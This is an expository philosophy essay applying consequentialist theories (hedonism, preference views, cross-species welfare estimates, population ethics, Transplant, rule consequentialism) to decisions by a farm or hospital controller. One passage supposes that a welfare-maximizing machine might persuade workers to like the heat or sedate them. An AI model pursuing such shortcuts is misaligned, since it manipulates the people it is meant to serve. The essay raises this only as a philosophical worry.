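During a heatwave, a farm's controller has only enough electricity to cool either a bunkhouse where ten workers are resting or a shed that holds two hundred hens. Nobody will die, but whichever group isn't cooled will have a miserable afternoon. If hens count at all, V has to include their losses and the workers' in the same unit. Someone therefore has to decide what makes an afternoon good or bad for a being, and how bad a hot afternoon is for a hen compared with a person.

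### Pleasure and preferences

Hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain, fits the heatwave well, since the heat is presumably bad for both groups because of how it feels. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that pain isn't just the absence of pleasure, and that people sometimes feel both at once or neither. A hedonist therefore has to decide how much pleasure makes up for a given pain.

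Robert Nozick's 1974 *experience machine* is the best-known test of hedonism. People connected to the machine believe they are spending time with friends or winning Nobel prizes, and they enjoy it as much as they would if it were really happening.

1. If only pleasure and pain mattered, it would be irrational to refuse a reliable machine that offered more pleasure and less pain than ordinary life.
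2. It doesn't seem irrational to refuse.
3. So other things matter too, such as real friendship, knowledge and achievement.

Fred Feldman answers the experience machine objection by arguing that some pleasure consists in being pleased that something is true. A mother can be pleased that her daughter got good grades, and on his account this kind of pleasure exists only if the daughter really got them, so the machine can't supply it. But on this view, two people can feel exactly the same and differ in welfare, which many hedonists wanted to deny. Another reply is that people refuse to use the machine because they are attached to the life they have. When Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to imagine that they had been on such a machine all along, about half chose to stay on it.

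The experience machine is also a weaker objection to hedonism about hens' welfare than about humans'. A hen may want shade and a dust bath, but it is hard to believe she would mind if they were perfect illusions.

The main rival to hedonism is the view that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. Someone who prefers real friends to imaginary ones is worse off on the experience machine, however it feels. But preferences can be misinformed. A person may prefer to drink what is in a glass because she thinks it is beer, when it is acid. Others may want to die only because they are depressed, or to spend their lives learning to write as small as possible. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 to count only informed desires that would survive therapy. This excludes the desire to drink the acid, but it may not exclude the desire to write tiny letters, and a theorist who excludes that desire because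 its object is worthless needs some other account of what is worthwhile.

Caspar Oesterheld argues that preferences are a better measure of welfare for machines to use than pleasure and pain. He thinks nobody can define pleasure or pain for arbitrary agents without relying on preferences, whereas preferences can be defined as whatever an agent acts towards. He also thinks a machine that satisfied preferences would avoid the outcomes people usually fear. For example, it wouldn't kill people for their organs if nobody wanted it to.

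This reassurance covers only results that *nobody* wants, and Oesterheld accepts that some preferences will outweigh others. Under his very broad definition, mice have weaker preferences than humans, bacteria have still weaker ones, and even objects we normally think of as inanimate can have preferences. A V restricted to sentient beings would still need a test for which beings can feel.

A capable machine might also find a shortcut under each account. A controller that maximized preference satisfaction could persuade the workers to like the heat, and one that maximized the balance of pleasure over pain could sedate them. Some consequentialists add friendship, knowledge or freedom to the list of goods, but they then have to weigh these against one another, and some of them think certain values can't be compared at all.

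### One being's welfare and another's

Comparing welfare is difficult even between two people. Suppose Jones wants something to happen and Smith wants it not to. We can find out what each would give up to get their way, but that doesn't show whose preference is stronger.

The mathematics of choice explains why. Suppose a function U represents everything a being would choose, including its choices between gambles. Then so does any function of the form

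> U′ = *k* × U + *c*, where *k* is greater than 0

Multiplying all of a hen's utilities by a thousand doesn't change the choices we would expect her to make. A researcher can find out how heavy a door she will push to reach a nest, and whether she will push a heavier one to reach shade. These tests compare her wants with one another, but they don't determine *k*, the scaling factor we need to compare her wants with a worker's.

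*Weighing Animal Welfare*, edited by Bob Fischer (2024), acknowledges that there is no accepted method for comparing welfare across species. Between people, we mostly assume that similar bodies and brains produce similar feelings. That assumption is less secure for hens, and it is almost no help with a digital mind that has neither body nor brain. One solution is to stipulate that every sentient being's worst possible state is 0 and its best is 1, but this simply assumes that a silkworm's worst state is as bad as a person's.

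### A formula for one group

We can estimate welfare across kinds of beings by dividing the problem into four numbers. One is a being's *welfare range*, the difference between the best and the worst it can feel or fare at a given time, on a scale where a human's range is 1.

> loss to a group = number of beings × probability of sentience × welfare range × change in each being's welfare, as a share of its range

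Suppose that, without cooling, each of the 10 workers would lose 0.2 of a human's welfare range for the afternoon, and each of the 200 hens would lose 0.5 of a hen's, because the shed is hotter. The workers are certainly sentient and a human's welfare range is set at 1, so their total is 10 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 = 2. The hens' total is 100 (200 × 0.5) multiplied by the probability that hens are sentient and by their welfare range relative to a human's. The two totals are equal when the product of that probability and range is 0.02.

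| Probability of sentience × welfare range | Workers' loss | Hens' loss | Controller should cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (for example, 0.9 × 0.3) | 2 | 27 | The hens |
| 0.02 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 0.01 (for example, 0.5 × 0.02) | 2 | 1 | The workers |

This applies the expected-value view to uncertainty about minds. It is also compatible with equal consideration, because a hen that can feel only a little has less welfare to lose.

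The two groups here are hot for the same length of time. If they weren't, the formula would need durations as well.

### Estimates of welfare ranges

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and their funders, made the most thorough attempt so far to estimate welfare ranges. Its researchers assumed hedonism, so a welfare range measures how intense an animal's pleasures and pains can be. They then considered different theories of whether these feelings serve to carry information, let animals compare options on a common scale, or help them learn. Each theory suggests abilities that might go with stronger feelings.

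The researchers searched the scientific literature on eleven farmed species for more than 90 such traits. They combined the results in several models and ran simulations to get a distribution for each species. They also allowed for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than we do, which they estimated roughly from the speed at which a flickering light starts to look steady. This is partly why some of the upper figures are greater than 1. The table shows seven of the eleven species.

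| Animal | Median | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 | 0.869 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 | 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 | 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 | 0.073 |

These figures already include the probability of sentience, so multiplying by it again would count the same uncertainty twice. The project's technical note, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, gives a median probability of 0.904 for chickens. At the median, the hens' loss is 33.2, compared with 2 for the workers. At the 5th percentile, the hens' loss is only 0.2, so on that estimate the controller should cool the workers.

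The expected-value view uses the average of the distribution, so the low end doesn't make the choice a toss-up. Since half the probability lies at or above 0.332 and no value is below zero, the average must be at least 0.166, which makes the hens' expected loss at least 16.6. Someone who gave this distribution only a one-in-eight chance of being sound, and otherwise took hens to feel nothing, should still cool the hens.

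The figures compare how intense feelings can be at a given time, not whole lives, so they don't mean that one person is worth three chickens. In an example from Rethink Priorities, a human who lives for eighty years has sixteen times the total capacity for welfare of an animal that has a range of 0.5 and lives for ten years.

Another of its examples uses, for illustration, a chicken welfare range that is 0.1 of a human's. If a human's welfare can run from −50 to 50, a chicken's can run from −5 to 5. Suppose a hen's welfare averages −2.5 over a year in a cage and −1.25 in a cage-free system. Moving her gains 1.25 units, or 0.025 of the distance between a neutral human life and one in full health, so moving forty hens for a year would do as much good as one year of healthy human life. But the neutral point need not be in the middle of the range. If chickens' welfare runs from −9 to 1, the range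 is the same size, but the same proportional reduction in suffering is worth 2.25 units.

The 2024 book kept the basic method but changed some of the numbers. Its averages are 0.40 for chickens, 0.44 for pigs and 0.24 for carp, and the carp figure is well above the earlier median. Fischer's summary of the main result in *New Open Access Book* is more cautious than the tables. Fischer writes that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than our worst.

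### How far to trust the estimates

Many people find the estimates too high. Rethink Priorities itself found it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, but let the result stand because it knew of no principled way to adjust it. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, objects that the scoring mostly records whether an animal has a trait, not how much of it. Shrimp and bonobos both count as social, for example, although bonobos have far more complex social lives. Brobin also argues that a list of 5,000 traits instead of a few dozen would probably widen the gap between species, and that it is unclear whether some traits indicate a wider or narrower range. Anxiety, for instance, might block out other feelings without making an animal's worst moments any worse.

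In a reply under the post, Fischer agreed with all these limitations and called the models "toy models". But he pointed out that scoring traits by degree would lower some estimates, while better research on neglected animals such as fish would raise others. He also said that we should have little confidence in the alternatives.

A more damaging criticism is that the traits are not independent evidence of how strongly an animal can feel. *Two critiques of Rethink Priorities' Moral Weights Project* points out that a pig gets separate credit for behaviour that resembles anxiety, fear, panic and depression, though a pig that shows one of these will very likely show the others. All the traits also depend on the assumption that what an animal can do indicates how strongly it can feel, and if that assumption is false, scoring well on thirty traits is no better evidence than scoring well on one.

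According to the same critique, black soldier flies, which have about 100,000 neurons to our 86 billion, show 12 of 46 traits. Someone who was almost sure that flies feel nothing should become somewhat more open to the possibility that they may feel something, and somewhat less trusting of the traits as evidence. This reasoning is sound, but its strength depends on whether the initial confidence was justified. Rethink Priorities doubts that we should trust any of our intuitions about how strongly animals feel.

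The choice of models also affects the hen case. The original estimates left out a model that assumes all sentient animals have the same range as humans. Brobin describes a mixture that includes it, and *Two critiques* gives its weight as 10 per cent. With a probability of sentience of about 0.9, that model alone adds 0.09 to the average for hens, more than four times the 0.02 at which the controller's choice changes. In that version, a researcher's decision to give the equality model a tenth of the weight is enough to reach the verdict without the evidence about what hens can do.

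Neuron counts are the most popular alternative. In a comment on Brobin's post, Vasco Grilo suggests that welfare ranges might follow a power of the number of neurons:

> welfare range = (animal's neurons ÷ human's neurons)^*x*

He considers values of *x* from 0 to 2 reasonable, and treats the result as already adjusted for sentience. A chicken has about 220 million neurons, roughly 0.0026 times as many as a human.

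| *x* | Hen's range | Hens' loss | Controller should cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | The hens |
| 0.188 | 0.33 | 33 | The hens |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 5 | The hens |
| 1 | 0.0026 | 0.26 | The workers |

The choice changes when *x* is about 0.66. Grilo finds that an *x* of 0.188 reproduces the book's estimates fairly well, but this doesn't show that the estimates are correct. Nothing shows that *x* should be 1 either. Many neurons may serve tasks unrelated to feeling, such as arithmetic, and neurons differ in size, firing rate and number of connections.

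Giving simple scepticism a share of the weight reduces the estimates only in proportion to that share. A defender of the project, replying to *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly*, points out that a 20 per cent probability of animals having no welfare range at all would cut the estimates by a fifth, not tenfold.

Averaging the same estimates can favor different actions depending on the unit, a problem that *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* discusses. Suppose a hen's range is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1 of a human's. The average is 0.0505, so the hens' loss is about 5 and the controller should cool them. If we instead take a hen's range as the unit, a human's range is equally likely to be 1,000 or 10, for an average of 505. The workers' loss is then 1,010 and the hens' is 100, so the controller should cool the workers.

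People usually use human pain as the fixed unit because we know from our own experience what it is like, whereas we are unsure about a hen's. That seems reasonable for most purposes. It is less convincing if we are unsure how much *any* brain process contributes to feeling, because then we are also unsure how much feeling our own pains involve.

### Vast numbers and small probabilities

The hens outnumber the workers by twenty to one, and other animals outnumber humans by far more. Jeff Sebo accepted on the podcast Examining Ethics that giving some weight to every being with a realistic chance of mattering morally could mean considering a vast number of beings.

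Suppose the controller has a third option, which is to pump water onto a parched hectare of soil. The soil contains ten billion nematodes, which are tiny worms. The technical note gives one species of nematode a median probability of sentience of 0.004. If each worm has a welfare range of one ten-millionth and would lose half of it in the drought, the loss is

> 10,000,000,000 × 0.004 × 0.0000001 × 0.5 = 2

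This equals what the workers would lose. If the range is one millionth, the worms' loss is 20 and the workers should go without. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two ranges or rule out one a thousand times smaller. A more extreme case comes from *Metabolic rate and welfare of animal populations*, which scales welfare by the energy that organisms use at rest. On several versions of this scaling, soil microbes or trees have more total welfare than all humans.

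The probability of 0.004 also applies to all the worms at once, because if nematodes can't feel, none of the ten billion loses anything. The controller would leave the workers in the heat to water the field, despite a 99.6 per cent probability that watering it helps no worm.

A very small probability can dominate an expected value calculation wherever the stakes can grow faster than the probability shrinks. In a puzzle called *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical benefit in return. If you think there is any chance he is telling the truth, he can name a benefit large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

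The obvious repair is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon suggested one in ten thousand, reasoning that a healthy man of fifty-six ignores about that chance of dying within the day. This would exclude the mugger's claim but not the worms, whose probability is forty times the threshold. Raising the threshold to one in a hundred would exclude the worms, but the controller would then also have to ignore a 0.9 per cent chance of burning down the bunkhouse.

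Thresholds also cause problems when many small risks add up. Suppose a chemical gives each of 100 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. If the factory's controller ignores each person's risk as too small, it ignores about a hundred deaths. If it considers everyone together, at least one death is almost certain and the threshold doesn't apply. So whether the deaths count depends on whether the controller assesses the risks separately or together. A threshold for sentience also creates sudden jumps in weight. If a single study moved nematodes from just below the threshold to just above it, ten billion worms would go from no weight to full expected weight.

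Another fix is to let total value level off as the number of beings grows, so that the value of any number of worms stays below some limit. But then, in a world with a large enough population, adding a million tortured people would barely lower the total.

### Beings that gain more than others

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined *utility monsters*, beings that always gain far more from a resource than others lose by giving it up. Suppose each unit of the farm's electricity raises a worker's welfare by 1 and a monster's by 50. If outcomes are ranked by total welfare, the best one gives the monster every unit, however long the workers have gone without electricity.

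Ordinary creatures benefit less from a resource the more of it they already have. An hour of cooling helps someone who has had none far more than someone who is already cool, so maximizing total welfare usually means spreading resources around. Derek Parfit doubted in 1984 that we can really imagine a being whose life is so much better than ours that it would be worth sacrificing everyone else for it. If we can't, our horror at that sacrifice is poor evidence about what would be right.

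Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), argue that technology might produce such beings in less mysterious ways. A digital mind might need little energy, run much faster than a brain, or have an unusually wide range of feeling. If a mind that runs a thousand times faster than ours feels as much in each of its own seconds as we do, it could enjoy a thousand pleasant hours for every hour it runs, even if no single moment were beyond our imagination.

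Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise for a very rich future. Giving 99.99 per cent of resources to such minds and 0.01 per cent to humans would produce almost as much total welfare as giving the minds everything, and humans might still be far richer than they are today. This would help if total resources were enormous, but on the farm, 0.01 per cent of the electricity wouldn't be enough to run a cooler.

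A prioritarian gives benefits more weight the worse off the recipient is, and so can refuse on principle to favor the monster. Suppose each being contributes the square root of its welfare level to the total. Raising a monster from 10,000 to 10,050 adds about 0.25, whereas raising a worker from 1 to 2 adds about 0.41, so the prioritarian gives the electricity to the worker.

The same rule has a drawback when applied to hens. In this example, hens are certainly sentient, but their welfare range is only 0.01 of a human's, so a hen's range is 1 on a scale where a human's is 100. The heat reduces each worker's welfare from 60 to 40 and each hen's from 0.6 to 0.1.

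| Ranking | Workers' loss | Hens' loss | Controller should cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare | 200 | 100 | The workers |
| Sum of square roots | 14.2 | 91.7 | The hens |

The hens get priority because they are at the bottom of the welfare scale, and they would be there even at their happiest. Peter Vallentyne's "Of Mice and Men" (2005) discusses this problem, in which giving priority to the worse off seems to require transferring a great deal from people to mice. We could instead measure how well off a being is by how close it comes to the highest welfare it could have. A contented hen would then no longer count as deprived, but a monster that had achieved only a tenth of its potential would, even if it were better off than anyone else alive. This revision therefore brings back the problem that priority was meant to solve.

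### Minds that can be copied

Suppose the farm's computer runs a sentient program, and somebody starts an identical copy on a second machine. Both copies go through exactly the same unpleasant hour. Bostrom argued in "Quantity of Experience" (2006) that the second copy doubles the suffering. If identical experiences counted only once, and the universe is so large that every possible experience already occurs somewhere, hurting someone would never add any pain to the world.

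That is a strong argument for counting copies, but it doesn't settle what a copy is. Engineers sometimes make a computer more reliable by performing every step on three processors and taking the majority result. If a mind ran on such a computer, it wouldn't be obvious whether there was one mind or three, and the answer would determine how much the pain counts.

Copying can also change the number of beings quickly. The workers' total loss in the heat is 2. A program with a human-sized welfare range would lose only 0.2 without power, but eleven copies of it would lose 2.2 and should get the electricity. A voting system could guard against this by giving all the copies a single shared vote. That rule would be hard to defend for welfare, because each copy would suffer just as much if the others didn't exist. The controller can still judge whether it is right to make the copies, but this requires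 ranking outcomes in which different beings exist.

### Total and average welfare

With a fixed number of beings, ranking outcomes by total welfare gives the same order as ranking them by average welfare, since the average is just the total divided by that number. The two rankings can differ when the choice affects how many beings exist. Suppose the farm's owner can keep either 200 hens at a welfare of 5 each or 1,000 hens at 2 each. Keeping 1,000 hens gives the higher total (2,000 rather than 1,000), but keeping 200 gives the higher average.

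Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that, on the total view, any population of very happy people is worse than some larger population whose members have lives barely worth living, because the larger population has more total welfare. He called this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. It is especially relevant to beings that take few resources to create. If a billion digital minds with faint pleasures need fewer resources than one town, the total view may imply that replacing the town would be better.

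The average view avoids this but has strange results of its own, which are worse when species differ. If ten workers are at 60, adding 200 contented hens at 0.6 raises the total from 600 to 720 but lowers the average from 60 to about 3.4. On the average view, it would therefore be better if the hens had never existed, although they enjoy their lives and harm nobody. And if everyone alive were at −10, adding someone at −5 would raise the average, so creating them would count as an improvement even though their life would be miserable.

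One could instead count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some *critical level* above zero. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but adding a life that is good but below the level then makes things worse, and adding enough such lives is worse than adding one person in agony. Hens with a small welfare range might never reach the level. Another proposal is to ignore beings who will exist only if we choose to create them. The owner could then ignore the misery of chicks when deciding whether to breed them, which seems wrong. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that most people find compelling, so any choice of V will violate at least one of them.

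Some consequentialists would give suffering more weight than happiness. In the simplest version,

> value of an outcome = happiness − *w* × suffering

where *w* is greater than 1. Suppose each of 1,000 hens would have 5 units of happiness and 3 of suffering. With *w* = 1, their lives add 2,000 to the total. With *w* = 2, they subtract 1,000, and it would be better not to breed them. This weighting also blocks the Repugnant Conclusion where lives barely worth living contain a good deal of suffering, though not where they contain only mild pleasure.

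The weight would apply to people as well. Someone with 5 units of happiness and 3 of suffering might think her life well worth the suffering, yet with *w* = 2 her life counts as making the world worse. If the weight is so large that no happiness can make up for any suffering, the best outcome is one without sentient beings. R. N. Smart raised this objection in 1958, when he imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. A defender can reply that in practice an attempt would cause terror and probably fail. That is a good reason not to try, but it applies only if the weapon is unreliable.

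## Rights, rules and harming one to benefit many

In R. N. Smart's example, a ruler had to kill everyone to bring about the supposedly best outcome. A more common objection to act consequentialism involves only one victim and applies even if happiness and suffering have equal weight.

*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) develops the case usually called *Transplant*, which builds on work by Philippa Foot. A surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has just come in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks for his organs, and he sympathizes but refuses. She could kill him anyway and save all five.

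The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the details that the objection needs: none of the five can be saved any other way, they will all recover fully, nobody will find out where the organs came from, and the surgeon has very good reason to believe all this. Without these details, a consequentialist could easily explain why the surgeon shouldn't operate. For example, if discovery would frighten away so many patients that 200 people died, a 2 per cent chance of discovery would cancel the gain of four lives.

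1. If act consequentialism is true, an act is wrong whenever an available alternative has a better outcome.
2. Operating has a better outcome than refusing to operate, because one person dies instead of five.
3. So if act consequentialism is true, it is wrong for the surgeon to refuse.
4. But it is not wrong for her to refuse. It would be wrong for her to operate.
5. So act consequentialism is false.

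Thomson reports that everybody she asked thought the surgeon may not operate. The usual explanation is that the young man has a right not to be killed, which puts a *constraint* on the surgeon. A constraint is a moral rule against an act that holds even when the act would have the best outcome. Transplant is harder for consequentialists than the case of Jim, who could save nineteen captives by shooting one, because Jim's victim would have died anyway.

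### Accepting the verdict

Some utilitarians reject the fourth premise. Following T. L. S. Sprigge (1965), they argue that our moral intuitions developed to fit ordinary situations and are a poor guide to one as strange as this. In real hospitals, patients' bodies can reject transplanted organs, and colleagues can reveal the killing. A surgeon who was willing to kill patients would do great harm, so even a utilitarian should want surgeons never to consider it.

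This explains why we would be horrified by a real surgeon who operated. It doesn't fully explain our judgment of the imaginary surgeon, because people who accept that the operation will work and stay secret still tend to think she wrongs the young man. A utilitarian who distrusts this intuition needs a reason to trust the intuitions that support utilitarianism, such as the judgment that five deaths are worse than one.

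Utilitarians have a better argument when more lives are at stake. Many people who believe in constraints think it would be permissible to kill one person to save a million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they never specify where between five and a million the killing becomes permissible, and that any particular threshold seems arbitrary. A consequentialist can set the threshold where the benefits begin to exceed the harms, including side effects such as fear. But a vague boundary can still separate cases that really differ, as the boundary between childhood and adulthood does.

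### Counting killings as worse than deaths

Consequentialists who agree that the surgeon should refuse can try to reject the second premise by changing V. Suppose each death from illness has a value of −1 and each killing −10. Operating then has a total value of −10 and refusing −5, so the surgeon should refuse.

This change fails if the five patients need organs because five murderers attacked them. If they die, there will be five killings, worth −50, and the surgeon can reduce the number to one by operating. Under the new ranking, she should operate, but most people still think she shouldn't. A consequentialist who ranks outcomes by how many rights people violate has the same problem, because the surgeon would violate one person's right not to be killed to prevent five such violations. Most people seem to think that the surgeon has a duty not to kill, rather than a duty to minimize killing.

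On the numbers above, the new ranking also forbids pulling the lever in the trolley problem, which many people think is permissible. A bystander who pulls the lever kills one person, and if he doesn't, he lets five die. Foot had explained why the surgeon may not operate by claiming that killing one is worse than letting five die. Thomson rejected that claim in 1985 because she thought the bystander may divert the trolley. She later decided that she had been wrong to reject it, but *Thomson's Trolley Problem* argues that her change of mind was a mistake.

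### Ranking outcomes from the surgeon's own position

The economist Amartya Sen proposed in 1982 that the value of an outcome can depend on who is evaluating it, and Portmore has since developed the idea. An observer can rank the operation higher because it leads to fewer killings, while the surgeon ranks it lower because she herself would kill someone. The table gives −10 to each killing by the surgeon and −1 to any other death, and compares this agent-relative ranking with the two simpler ones.

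It also includes a version in which the surgeon poisoned the five patients because they had left her money in their wills. She now regrets it, and if they die, she will have murdered them.

| Why the five need organs | Every death counts −1 | Every killing counts −10 | Only the surgeon's killings count −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are ill | Operate (−1 against −5) | Refuse (−5 against −10) | Refuse (−5 against −10) |
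| Five murderers attacked them | Operate (−1 against −5) | Operate (−10 against −50) | Refuse (−5 against −10) |
| The surgeon poisoned them | Operate (−1 against −5) | Operate (−10 against −50) | Operate (−10 against −50) |

The agent-relative ranking gives the common verdict about the murderers, but it tells the surgeon who poisoned her patients to operate. Thomson thinks she plainly must not. Thomson accepts that letting her victims die would make what the surgeon did worse than if she had killed only the young man, and concludes that knowing which act is worse doesn't settle which is permissible. (According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people find this version less clear than the others.)

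A theorist could respond by giving extra weight to killings that the surgeon commits *now*. This would give the verdict Thomson wants, but she asks why the present tense should matter so much. It is hard to answer her by pointing to anything better or worse about the outcomes.

Philosophers disagree about whether a theory with an agent-relative ranking still counts as consequentialist, but such a theory no longer ranks outcomes only by welfare. The young man loses the same amount whether the surgeon or a stranger kills him, so the extra −9 for the surgeon's own killing doesn't measure anybody's loss.

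Brad Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, doubts that it is worse for you to do something bad than for two other people each to do something equally bad. He also objects that a theory that starts with such values has to assume them instead of explaining them. He thinks we should prefer a simpler theory if it fits our moral convictions equally well.

### Judging acts by rules

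Hooker believes that *rule consequentialism* is such a theory. Its supporters can accept the argument's conclusion that act consequentialism is false, because they judge acts by rules and use consequences only to choose the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* compares several formulations. The one most relevant here is roughly this:

> An act is wrong if and only if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one with the highest expected value if nearly everyone in each new generation came to accept it.

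*Accepting* a rule involves being motivated to follow it, not just obeying it. When people accept a rule against theft, their neighbours can feel safe even when nobody has an opportunity to steal. The definition refers to *nearly* everyone because a society in which everybody accepted and obeyed the rules would have no use for rules about punishment. A common suggestion for "nearly everyone" is ninety per cent.

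The reference to *new generations* means that the burden of teaching a code to children counts against it, but the burden of persuading adults to give up their old beliefs does not. Otherwise, a sexist code could rank highest because people who already accepted it would be hard to retrain. Suppose a simple code would be worth 100 once people accepted it, and teaching it would subtract 1, while a more complicated code would be worth 105, and teaching it would subtract 7. The simple code is better, with a net value of 99 rather than 98.

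In Transplant, the relevant rule would let doctors kill a patient for organs whenever they believed this would do the most good. Doctors make mistakes, so some of these killings would do more harm than good. Patients who knew about the rule would also be afraid to see a doctor. The best code therefore forbids such operations, and the surgeon acts wrongly if she operates, even though her calculation is correct.

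The best code would permit killing in some cases. Hooker includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, which overrides the other rules. A disaster has to be much worse to justify killing an innocent person than to justify breaking a small promise, so the code can permit killing one person to save a million without permitting it to save five. Hooker accepts that such a rule will be somewhat vague.

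A critic can ask why other doctors' mistakes should make it wrong for *this* surgeon to operate, when she knows she isn't making one. The rule consequentialist may reply that she shouldn't claim a permission she would deny to others. But the surgeon can say that she would permit anyone to kill in the rare cases where they know it is for the best. If people were taught this permission, many would use it when they only thought they knew. That is a strong reason not to teach it, but it doesn't obviously follow that someone who does know acts wrongly.

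### The collapse objection

In an essay for Reducing Suffering, Oesterheld raises the best-known problem for rule consequentialism. He argues that if the right rules are those with the best consequences when people follow them, we need only one rule, which is to do whatever act consequentialism requires.

We can reach the same result gradually by starting with the rule "never take organs without consent". When we find a case where taking them would save more lives, we add an exception, and we do the same for each further case. Each exception improves the consequences of following the rule, and once we have added them all, the rule permits exactly what act consequentialism permits. Rule consequentialism has then *collapsed* into a more complicated statement of act consequentialism.

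Hooker answers that we should compare the consequences of accepting rules, not just of following them. If the rule against stealing had a long list of exceptions, people would be tempted to think an exception applied whenever they wanted something. Their neighbours would know this and trust them less. Children would also find such a rule hard to learn. A short rule can therefore have better consequences overall, even though it sometimes forbids the best act.

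This is a good answer for human beings, but Oesterheld also objects that if we choose rules by some other test, such as whether they are easy to apply, anyone who follows them will sometimes knowingly bring about a worse outcome. He thinks such a person is in practice a deontologist, someone who follows rules for reasons other than the consequences of each act.

Other philosophers object that it is incoherent to choose rules for the good they do and then follow them when breaking them would do more good. The objection seems to apply to the rule consequentialists described in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, who believe that utility is the only thing good in itself and that this is why their rules are the right ones. Hooker replies that his theory makes only two claims, that consequences determine the best rules and that these rules determine which acts are wrong. Neither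 claim requires anyone to maximize the good. Card (2007) rejects this defence in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*.

I think the defence succeeds against the charge of contradiction, but Hooker has to support the theory without assuming that only outcomes matter. He does so mainly by arguing that the theory fits our moral convictions better than rival theories do.

 

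One of those convictions is that the surgeon shouldn't operate, so the theory gives anyone who doubts this little independent reason to believe it.

### One policy in many copies

Hooker's answer to the collapse objection depends on facts about people. Copying a rule with ten thousand exceptions onto a computer takes hardly more effort than copying a short one, and a program need not have selfish desires that tempt it to misuse the exceptions. If every copy runs the same software, every copy also accepts the rule. Patients still have to understand the rule well enough to trust it, which is a reason to keep it fairly simple. But the best moral code for programs could probably have many more exceptions than the best one for people, and so come closer to act consequentialism.

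The consequences of a choice also change when an agent runs in many copies. Suppose one program selects treatments in a thousand hospitals and controls their surgical robots. Ten million people use these hospitals each year, and 100 Transplant cases arise. The manufacturer can install a version that operates in such cases or one that refuses, and it must publish its choice. If the program operates, 1 per cent of patients stay away from hospital, and one in a hundred of them dies of something the hospital would have treated.

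| Effect, compared with refusing | One secret operation | Published policy of operating |
|---|---|---|
| Patients saved by transplants | 5 | 500 |
| People killed for their organs | 1 | 100 |
| Deaths among people who stay away | 0 | 1,000 |
| Net lives saved | 4 | −600 |

The secret operation saves four lives, but the published policy loses 600, not counting the fear of the patients who still come. The policy does more harm than good if more than 0.4 per cent of patients stay away.

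Act consequentialism is enough for the manufacturer to reach this verdict. Installing the program is a single act, and its outcome includes the deaths of people who avoid hospitals, so act consequentialism forbids installing the version that operates. All the copies will actually follow the policy, whereas rule consequentialists ask what would happen if nearly everyone accepted a rule, even if that never happens.

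It is less clear what a single copy ought to do once the manufacturer has installed the version that refuses. If a fault makes only this copy operate, the others still refuse, and four more people live. If the program's own reasoning leads it to operate, every copy in the same situation does so too, and patients soon find out. Comparing a policy of operating with a policy of refusing, each followed by all the copies, seems more appropriate, because a fault isn't the program's choice. But anyone who counts only what this copy's act *causes* can object that this copy has no influence on the others.

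Agent-relative rankings face a related problem. Suppose five copies of a program malfunction and poison five patients, and a sixth copy could save the patients by killing a healthy man. If all the copies are one agent, the sixth is like the surgeon who poisoned her own patients, and under the agent-relative ranking in the earlier table it should kill the man. If each copy is a separate agent, the case is like the five murderers, and the sixth should refuse. It seems odd that the right action should depend on whether we count the copies as one agent or six.

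The figure of 1 per cent is invented, and philosophers disagree about how much trust would suffer. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, D. H. Hodgson, John Hospers and John Harsanyi argued that trust would break down in a society whose members tried to calculate the overall good in every decision, while Peter Singer and David Lewis denied it.

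People might welcome the policy. In "The Survival Lottery" (1975), John Harris imagined a society in which a central computer picks a healthy person at random to die whenever that person's organs could save two or more patients. In the hospital example, each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed each year and, if everyone is equally likely to need organs, a 1 in 20,000 chance of being saved. If people found this reassuring and nobody avoided the hospital, the policy would save 400 lives a year, and act consequentialism would require it.

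Critics say that the argument from trust gives the wrong reason for refusing. The young man objects that the surgeon would kill him, not that other people would miss their check-ups. It would be strange if he lost his protection because the public became better at judging risks. Some critics make the same objection to rule consequentialism, and others argue that a rule against killing innocent people doesn't depend on facts about human psychology.

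A consequentialist can reply that the young man's death does count against the operation, whatever other people feel. That is true, but the critics think his death should be enough to rule out the operation, while for a consequentialist it is outweighed by the five deaths the operation would prevent.

If people want a strict rule against taking organs, Oesterheld's preference-satisfying machine might have to behave as though it followed one. This could protect the young man even if killing him would not make anyone avoid hospitals, but only as long as people's wishes for such a rule outweigh the patients' wishes to live.

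### Whether the objection extends to animals

Many people who condemn the surgeon would accept a similar trade among animals. If a vet could save five cats by killing a healthy stray and using its organs, some people would find this distasteful, but far fewer would call it monstrous. Many also accept culling deer so that the rest of the herd doesn't starve. Nozick discussed the position "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, but doubted it was adequate even for animals.

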